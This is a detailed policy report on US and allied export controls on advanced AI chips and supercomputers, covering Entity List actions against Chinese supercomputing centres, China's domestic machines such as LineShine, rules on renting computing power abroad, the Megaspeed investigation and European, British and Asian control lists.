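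Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required foundries to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers from China cannot get authorized status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A front company could once rely on a foundry not knowing about its links to China, but now it has to show that it qualifies.

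### The listings and the military links alleged

The first supercomputer case concerned Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which the National University of Defense Technology, part of the PLA, built with American processors. The machines ranked first in the TOP500 in 2010 and 2013 respectively. On 18 February 2015, BIS added the university and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List, saying that the Tianhe machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The university's military status was public, but BIS gave no evidence of nuclear work.

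In June 2019 BIS listed Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and three companies in the Hygon group, which made server processors with technology licensed from the American company AMD. It cited their work on exascale computers and their ties to military users. BIS wrote that an institute of the PLA's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute, and that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers. These claims are more specific than the one about the Tianhe machines. Some linked the timing to trade policy. The South China Morning Post's *US bans exports to five Chinese technology entities*, for example, said the listing could complicate talks between Presidents Trump and Xi the following week.

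When BIS listed the Shenzhen centre in April 2021, it also listed Phytium, two organisations behind the Sunway processors, and the national centres in Jinan, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. According to the defence publisher Janes, BIS accused all seven of building supercomputers used by "China's military actors", in its military modernisation "and/or" in its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The wording does not show which accusation applies to which organisation. In the October 2022 rule, BIS added that facilities of this type helped to design stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles.

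Public evidence was strongest against Phytium. In the week of the listing, The Washington Post reported that Phytium processors ran a supercomputer at a military aerodynamics centre in southwestern China, where researchers simulated hypersonic flight. The evidence against the regional centres was much weaker. They also serve universities and companies, and a military user could be one customer among hundreds. China's foreign ministry responded to the listing by saying that American "containment and suppression" could not hold back China's progress, according to TechRadar's *US adds Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist*.

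BIS continued to add names. In June 2023 it listed a company tied to Shanghai's city supercomputing centre, as Cao, in *Tech war*, reported.

### The machines China built

Tianhe-2 was the first flagship Chinese supercomputer to lose its American supplier. Its owners planned to upgrade it with newer Intel processors and bring its peak to about 100 petaFLOPS in 2015. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to export the parts, and later refused one. The defence university replaced the machine's Intel accelerators with its own design, the Matrix-2000, and kept the existing Intel processors. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached a peak of about 100 petaFLOPS and entered the TOP500 in June 2018.

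By then China already had a faster computer, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. It took first place in June 2016, using Chinese-designed processors with 260 cores each.

| Machine | First public result | Speed in the 64-bit test (petaFLOPS) | Main source of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.9 | Intel |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93 | Sunway processors |
| Tianhe-2A | June 2018 | 61.4 | Matrix-2000 accelerators |
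| OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | About 2021, in research papers | Never submitted | Chinese processors |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 | LX2 processors |

Neither TaihuLight's successor, OceanLight, nor the defence university's Tianhe-3 ever appeared in the TOP500. Outsiders know of them mainly from papers that Chinese scientists entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. One team won it in November 2021 for work on OceanLight. Frontier, the first American exascale computer, entered the TOP500 six months later, so China may well have built an exascale machine first.

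China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the listings of Sugon and the Wuxi centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 2023. Both dates can be right if China first withheld its fastest machines and later stopped submitting any. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention.

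The withdrawal made the ranking a poor guide to Chinese computing. China had 228 systems on the list in November 2019. It had 18 in November 2026, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Most of that fall must reflect secrecy or a loss of interest in the ranking, since China did not switch off 200 large computers without replacing them. Listing the centres therefore deprived US analysts of a regular source of information about them.

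LineShine is the best recent example of what a listed centre can build. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the national centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and both centres are on the Entity List. LineShine's makeup is surprisingly similar to El Capitan's. It has 45,360 processors, each with a 64-bit peak of 60.3 trillion operations a second, while El Capitan has about 46,000 at 62.7 trillion each, according to Dongarra's figures. LineShine uses about 42 per cent more power.

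If both machines ran at full load and electricity cost 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference of 12.5 megawatts would add roughly $9 million a year to the electricity bill, which a national laboratory could afford.

LineShine is also better balanced than TaihuLight was. Dongarra compares them on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on memory and communication and resembles many scientific programs more closely than the main TOP500 test does. TaihuLight achieved 0.371 petaFLOPS on HPCG, about 0.3 per cent of its peak. LineShine achieves 22 petaFLOPS, almost 60 times as much, though it is only 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on the main test. It ranks first on HPCG too, ahead of El Capitan at 17.4.

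Scientists have run single calculations that used most of LineShine. One application simulates airflow around an entire aircraft, using about 10 billion cells, and another studies turbulence close to a wall. Dongarra presents them as civilian research. The same methods would help someone design a military aircraft or missile, though nothing in his report shows that anyone has used LineShine for that.

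Another sign of recovery appeared on the November 2026 list, which includes a system owned by the state-owned operator China Telecom that uses 56-core Hygon processors and accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX. It is the first machine with Hygon chips on the list since November 2018, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Hygon had lost access to new AMD technology but continued to develop processors.

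### Whether denial sped up Chinese design

Many people have taken these machines as proof that export controls backfired, arguing that the refusal of Intel's licence forced China to design its own processors. *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, by the American market-research firm Jon Peddie Research, makes the more modest claim that LineShine proves the controls did not stop China's supercomputing ambitions. Others reply that the Chinese government was already paying for domestic processors and would have used them sooner or later.

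The February 2015 listing very probably did not create China's processor industry. TaihuLight appeared only sixteen months later, which is too little time to design a processor, manufacture tens of thousands of copies and install them. LineShine took about three years from the start of hardware development. Sunway had also supplied the processors for a smaller supercomputer in Jinan in 2011.

The Matrix-2000 was well advanced too. Lu Yutong, who then worked at the defence university, described the accelerator at a conference in Germany in July 2015, five months after the listing. The university must have started designing it while still planning to buy from Intel.

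But denial probably did change which designs China used. The university had planned to use Intel chips in its most important computer but used its own instead. That gave the Matrix-2000 a large customer and its engineers experience with a full-size system. The switch also delayed the Guangzhou centre's machine, which reached its planned speed in 2018 instead of 2015. China as a whole lost much less time, because TaihuLight was available from 2016.

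LineShine fits the idea of acceleration better. Its hardware development began in 2023, two years after BIS listed the Shenzhen centre and shortly after the footnote 4 rule cut the centre off from foreign foundries. By then its designers had little choice but to use Chinese hardware. But China had already been pursuing self-sufficiency in supercomputing for well over a decade, and no public record shows what the centre would have bought if American chips had been available.

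Software made the change easier. TaihuLight had an unusual processor, and scientists often had to rewrite their programs extensively to use it well. LineShine's processors use the British company Arm's Armv9 instruction set, for which a great deal of software already exists. Its programming libraries are compatible with widely used open-source packages such as OpenBLAS and PyTorch, which anyone can download, and American export rules generally do not cover published software. *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the system fully domestic, which is an exaggeration, at least for the instruction set and much of the software.

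Nobody has publicly established who makes the LX2. Tom's Hardware notes that Jon Peddie Research attributes the design to Huawei. Tom's Hardware also names the 7-nanometre process of SMIC, China's largest foundry, as the obvious candidate for manufacturing, because the alternatives are closed to China. This is an inference by elimination, as no one has published an analysis of the chip. If SMIC did make the LX2, the controls did not stop it from producing at least 45,360 large processors, though it depends on foreign machines that it bought before later restrictions took effect or despite them.

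The origin of the memory is just as uncertain, since Dongarra's report does not name the supplier. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips placed next to the processor so that it can read data quickly, and the whole machine has about 1.5 million gigabytes. Chinese companies could import large quantities of this memory until December 2024, when the United States restricted sales to the whole country, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. LineShine's builders could therefore have bought foreign memory during the first year or more of the project. If they did, a second machine of the same kind would be harder to build, unless Chinese factories can now supply the memory or the builders have enough in stock.

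## Limits on renting computing power and on sales to third countries

The licence rules for AI chips apply to shipments, but a company can use a chip without having it shipped. A Chinese developer that cannot get Nvidia's B300 delivered to Shanghai can rent time on B300s in Malaysia, sending its programs and data over the internet and downloading the results. If it trains a model this way, it can keep the model's weights after the rental ends. For years BIS advised that such a service was outside its rules, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited guidance on cloud computing.

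The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, but it did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly equal to Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

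### The AI Diffusion Rule and the control of models

The Biden administration tried to close the gap in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, so that BIS could set conditions on who used them. Exceptions and quotas eased this requirement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 18 countries were in the most favoured tier. China and other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier.

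For countries in between, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports a national quota of 790 million in Total Processing Performance (TPP), or about 50,000 H100s. TPP is the speed score from the chip rules. A government could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances. A single customer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could apply for a general authorisation.

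The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so chip controls are less effective if the weights can be exported freely. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS limited this control to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone could still download published models.

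Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Industry and allied governments objected, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS instead issued guidance warning that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. It also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The guidance did not require a licence for ordinary commercial rentals.

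The suspension also left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence, though buyers could keep using chips they already had. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, concludes that American firms may have sold an unknown number of chips this way for more than a year. BIS had announced the requirement in 2023, and the need to repeat it suggests at least weak enforcement.

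BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the country tiers and the control on weights. By then it had tried another way of controlling models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in June on advanced models where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but allowed release to specific trusted partners. The law firm says it is new to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat access to a model as an export. Treating access as an export is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, which did not treat a foreigner's remote use of chips as one.

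### The data-centre rule

The replacement took effect on the day BIS removed the Diffusion Rule. BIS said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS (2026)). Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

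A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips concerned. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no general licence exceptions.

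An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings, because "linked data centers" count together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. According to Holland & Knight, a data centre also falls under the rule if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

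Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not tell them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than the older red flags, under which a supplier could defend itself by saying it knew little about the customers. The seller of a server now also has to audit its customer's customers, some of whom may have signed up through a reseller.

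The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand replaces its Thai customers with Chinese ones, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threat should worry operators that plan to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips more than those that already have all the chips they want.

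There is one exception, for computing used only in a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content. TikTok's video feed would seem to qualify. The exception does not cover any system that generates new content, and ByteDance would lose it if it also used the same rented chips to train a language model. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not left the country. As National Law Review points out, it therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster in Texas. American authorities can at least inspect that cluster and order its owner to cut off a customer, which they cannot easily do in Malaysia.

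BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule and now maintains that chips have always needed a licence if a restricted company would be the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's old advice on cloud services.

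The legal basis for the new rule is uncertain too. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control law to cloud access. The House passed the bill by a very large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without the Act, and notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition behind the 90-day licences. BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating the sale of a chip than for regulating what a Malaysian company does with a chip it has owned for two years.

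### Licences by country

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It reviews applications case by case and considers each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

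Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this country requirement if the supplier reports each month on the products, quantities and parties, but the data-centre control still applies to them. Oracle could therefore receive chips for a site in Malaysia without a country licence, but its supplier would need a data-centre licence if Oracle planned to rent ByteDance more than 12 million TPP there.

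The order for 64 eight-chip servers in the first section shows how the requirements work together. If the chips are H100s, the servers have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million.

| Buyer in Malaysia | Tenants | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese parent | Any | Yes, because of the parent |
| Malaysian parent | Malaysian only | Yes, because of the country |
| American parent | Malaysian only | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
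| American parent | One Chinese company using 300 of the 512 chips | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |

In the last case, the Chinese tenant uses 4.8 million TPP, which is well below the new threshold but more than half of the data centre. The table assumes that the 64 servers are the whole data centre, so in a larger one the same tenant might not trigger either requirement.

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into a favoured group of countries, citing its military partnership with the United States, and eased many export restrictions (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE*, 2026). The UAE government is approved. The only Emirati companies listed are the technology group G42, including its cloud subsidiary, and Core42 (Steptoe, *Department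 of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*). The companies' approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

BIS had already kept the Emirati licence requirement in July, although Holland & Knight presents it as a result of the November rule. The November rule added the worldwide data-centre control, which has no exception for approved Emirati companies. G42 can receive chips for its own customers without a licence, but its supplier would apparently need one if G42 rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

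### What a tenant can do below 12 million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay under the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review uses a TPP of 54,000 for the B300, which allows at most 222 chips.

| Chip | Most chips below the limit | Combined 16-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 749 | 2,536 |
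| H200 | 757 | 749 | 3,634 |
| B300 | 222 | about 550 | 1,776 |

For the same TPP, a tenant gets more from older chips than from the B300. The B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit arithmetic, so H100s are better for training a model at 16 bits. For running a finished model, H200s provide about twice the B300's memory bandwidth per unit of TPP. Chips below the 3A090 thresholds, such as the H20, apparently do not count towards the total.

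The following times assume 757 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed and the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Job | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens of new text | 4.2 × 10^21 | About 4 hours |
| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | About 4 weeks |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 8 months |
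| A training run sixteen times larger | 10^26 | Almost 11 years |

A company could not compete with the leading American developers within this limit. Eight months is a long time to wait for one mid-sized model, and developers also need chips for the many experiments before a final training run.

Running a model is much easier. If each H100 reached only a tenth of its peak 8-bit speed, the 757 chips could together produce about a million tokens a second from a model with 70 billion parameters, enough to serve some 20,000 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. An armed force could use this capacity to summarise intercepted messages, plan deliveries or search for weaknesses in software on a large scale, with a model it had downloaded for free.

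Most of the uses that BIS named in 2023 do not clearly need more than the threshold of 12 million TPP. Automatic target recognition, for example, can use models small enough for a drone to carry. A military user would need to exceed the threshold to train its own leading general-purpose model, or to run very large numbers of AI agents around the clock. The threshold is therefore better suited to slowing China's AI companies than to denying computing power to the Chinese army directly. It would affect the army mainly through the quality of the models those companies later supply.

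Even when the rented capacity is below the threshold, separate rules on military users and the Entity List still apply to military customers if the supplier knows who they are. An army may also be unwilling to send secret data to a foreign data centre, particularly when it can rent computing power at home. For less sensitive work, it could have a civilian company rent the capacity.

A tenant might also rent just under the limit in several places. The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily train one model across them, because chips at different sites would exchange results too slowly, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". But each site could hold its own copy of a model and answer users' questions separately.

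### Megaspeed

The most prominent investigation into these arrangements concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed that the investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. BIS agents later inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean officers. The departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether the company broke the law.

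The main allegation is that Megaspeed helped send about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips on to China. A second is that a related company in Malaysia kept receiving large shipments for eight months after June 2025. The New York Times reported these shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. According to trade records cited by the newspaper, the Malaysian company's purchases totalled at least $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026. Even at an assumed $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server, that would be almost 100,000 chips.

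Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In December 2025 it stated that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its operations within six months and found no evidence of violations (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026)). Nvidia said that month that its own review had found no diversion. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission for the later shipments.

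Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the company had no Chinese shareholders. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) names Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman and former Megaspeed executive, as the company's controlling shareholder. American officials reportedly suspect her of spying for Beijing, which the Chinese government denies. In late November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Blacklisting is an administrative decision that requires much less proof than a conviction.

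Megaspeed may have been able to serve Chinese customers by renting them computing power, without smuggling anything. Alibaba lent it money through subsidiaries in 2024 and is its largest customer, according to the Financial Times, as cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Such rentals appeared lawful at the time, but under BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule, they required a licence wherever Alibaba used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

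### Checking the location, the user and the use

One way to track chips abroad, as the Chip Security Act would require, is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets a maximum distance:

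distance ≤ 200,000 × round-trip time in seconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the signal would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot pass as a near one unless someone extracts its key and answers from another machine. If the owner disconnected the chip, officials would have to decide whether it was in China, in storage or broken.

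This method would help against the smuggling that Megaspeed is accused of and would cost far less than sending inspectors to count servers. It would have no effect on renting, because a rented chip stays where it is licensed to be.

Reports from operators can provide a cheaper but less precise check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a company that has imported 10,000 of them and runs them near full power should use about 7 megawatts for the chips alone. A much lower figure would suggest that some are idle or have been moved elsewhere.

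BIS relies on the ownership checks in the new rule to identify users. These should work reasonably well for large public companies such as Alibaba, which are unlikely to be able to hide a contract for thousands of chips. They will work less well for a new company with a nominee owner in a country whose company registers disclose little. Suppliers also depend on information from the data centre, which earns money from the tenant it is supposed to report.

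The use of the chips is the hardest to verify. An operator can often recognise a large training run, because thousands of chips stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange data, while the load from answering users' questions rises and falls during the day. The operator could detect a customer that claimed the recommender exception but trained a large language model. But it could not tell whether a vision model was being trained to find crop disease or tanks without examining the customer's data, which many legitimate customers would refuse to allow.

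## European and other allied controls outside the Wassenaar consensus, and the case of Russia

American rules cover most of the world's AI chips, but customs officers in Rotterdam enforce European law. If a Dutch dealer ships a server with eight B300s to Shanghai, the United States can later prosecute or blacklist the dealer. Customs officers have much better grounds for holding the shipment if a European control list covers the server. The Wassenaar entry for computers does not cover it, because the server rates about 3 weighted teraflops (WT) and the limit is 70.

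Because Russia reportedly blocks new entries of this kind, other members have begun to add matching controls to their own laws. Mondaq's *The UK Continues To Expand Its Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2025) calls these members the "Wassenaar Minus One" group.

### Matching entries and the American exception

The numbering of the new entries suggests that these governments worked together closely. The EU puts its additions in a "500 series", which *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists in full. BIS had introduced a similar series in September 2024, fourteen months before the EU's took effect, and many entries in the two series end in the same digits.

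| Item | EU entry | US entry |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A506 | 4A906 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 3A504 | 3A904 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 3E505 | 3E905 |
| 3D-printing equipment | 2B510 | 2B910 |

BIS rewards countries that adopt the same controls. Its September 2024 rule required a licence to send the newly controlled items almost anywhere, but it also created an exception called Implemented Export Controls. American companies can ship an item without a licence to any country that BIS lists in a table as having an equivalent control on that item. A country that has matched the American control on 3D printers but not the one on quantum computers qualifies only for the printers. The first version of the table included Japan, Britain, Canada and several EU states.

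The exception does not cover the AI chips in 3A090. Buyers in most allied countries need no American licence for these chips anyway, unless they have a Chinese parent company or rent a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. BIS therefore has less to offer a government in return for copying its chip thresholds.

### From national lists to the 500 series

EU governments first acted individually. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control items not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. Spain used it to control quantum computing and 3D printing in May 2023, and the Netherlands used it to control chipmaking machines in June. France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden also adopted national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

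The Commission publishes these lists together, and Article 10 then allows other member states to apply the same controls to their own exporters. The Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explains that this worked badly because member states did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, and nobody could be sure which other states would follow. Most of those that did follow planned to notify exporters individually, so there was no public rule for companies to look up.

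The Commission also warned of "forum shopping". A Spanish company that cannot get a licence to export a quantum computer can still sell it to a customer in another member state, because national controls do not apply to trade inside the EU. If the second state has no such control, the customer can legally send the computer on to China, and Spain would lose the business without preventing the export.

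The White Paper offered two ways to put blocked items on the common list. The Commission could propose a law, which the European Parliament and the Council would have to adopt. Or it could use a delegated act, which it already uses to update the list each year, if the member states first confirmed that they had made international commitments to control the items. In May 2024 officials from the member states wanted work on a new law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The Commission has since used delegated acts twice.

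| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Member states report their commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the new list | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| New list takes effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

The EU's route around the Wassenaar consensus took about six months from commitment to law in the first round and seven in the second. The United States took fifteen months to put Wassenaar's 2021 computer threshold into effect, so the EU's route is at least no slower than working through Wassenaar.

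Its legal footing is less secure, because the regulation allows delegated acts that follow commitments member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes (quoted in Akin), and Wassenaar as a body never adopted these controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) addresses this by stating that all the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Cyprus is not a member. An exporter who lost a licence might ask a court whether promises made outside a regime's own procedure count as commitments under it.

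The EU institutions seem content with the arrangement. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts ran for five years from September 2021. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission asked for five more years. The report was due nine months before the period ended but came out with less than two months left. The Commission adopted the second list a few days after the first period ended, so it must have treated the power as renewed.

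National lists still exist. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a new compilation from July 2026, which other member states can again choose to follow.

### Which chips the European list covers

The first round added entry 3A501.a.16, for chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 6,000, and 4A507, for computers that contain them. The European formula for TPP is the same as the American one.

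An explanatory note in the regulation contains an error that could mislead exporters. As examples of chips that just reach 6,000, it gives one that does 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The first does score 6,000, but the second scores 4,800, which is the American threshold, and the drafters probably carried it over from the American text. An A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, exceeds the second example but scores below 6,000 under the formula.

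The second round added chips with a TPP from 1,600 to just under 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92, the same figure as in the upper American tier. This band covers only chips designed for data centres (National Law Review, 2026). The table applies both lists to some Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Density | US tier | EU list, November 2025 | EU list, November 2026 |
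|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a | Yes | Yes |
| L40S | 5,864 | 9.6 | 3A090.a | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a | No | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a | No | Yes |
| L40 | 2,896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither | No | No |

For a year, the European chip entry did not cover the A100, the chip that the first American rule was written to control. The two lists still differ in two places. The American entry covers the RTX 4090 because it applies to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, while the European data-centre band excludes it as a graphics card for games. The L40 is a data-centre chip, but its density is too low for the European band, and the EU has no equivalent of the lower American tier. A gaming card that reached a TPP of 6,000 would be on both lists.

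The H20 is on neither list. BIS restricted it in April 2025 by a letter to Nvidia, which had no effect on European law.

Listing a chip also has different consequences in the United States and the EU. BIS publishes a presumption for each kind of sale, such as a presumption of denial for B300s bound for China. The European list establishes that an exporter needs permission, and the authorities of each member state then decide whether to grant it. Germany and Italy could reach different decisions on the same chip for the same Chinese buyer. A standing EU authorisation covers eligible exports to the United States, Britain, Japan and a few other close partners, but not to South Korea or Taiwan.

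Few companies design AI chips in Europe, so the control-list entries mostly apply to re-exports of American chips. These chips also remain under American control, so a dealer in Rotterdam may need both an American and a European licence. The European licence matters most when a dealer is willing to ignore American rules, or if the United States relaxes them again.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

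Britain has revised its chip control repeatedly. The first version, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, set a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for data transfer to and from other chips. It took effect in April 2024, six months after BIS announced that it was dropping the same test. In March 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) announced new technical limits for the control, aimed at the chips "most suitable for AI training".

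In December 2025, a month after the EU list took effect, Britain gave up its separate entries and aligned its dual-use list with the EU's, as *NTE 2025/30* (2025) announced. The national section of the *UK Dual-Use List* (2025) now ends at PL9012, just before the chip control's former number. The British text predates the new European band for data-centre chips, so an A100 falls outside the British chip entry until the government updates it.

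According to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway also copies the EU list and was expected to adopt the 2026 changes once they took effect in the EU.

Japan announced controls in April 2024 on quantum computers, the cryogenic circuits that run them, certain electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors. These controls match entries in the American and European series. Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking machines have affected China more.

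South Korea is a Wassenaar member and follows its common control lists. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. When the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, it used a foreign direct product rule to cover what the two companies make in Korea.

Taiwan cannot join Wassenaar, but it bases its list of "strategic high-tech commodities" on the EU's. Items the EU adds can therefore become part of Taiwanese law without Taiwan having a say in them. In June 2025 Taiwan also put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply them with listed goods.

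American law is the main control on AI chip exports from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan but fall under American jurisdiction, and a South Korean or Japanese designer that wanted to sell a fast chip to China would usually depend on American tools or technology to produce it.

### Openings between the lists

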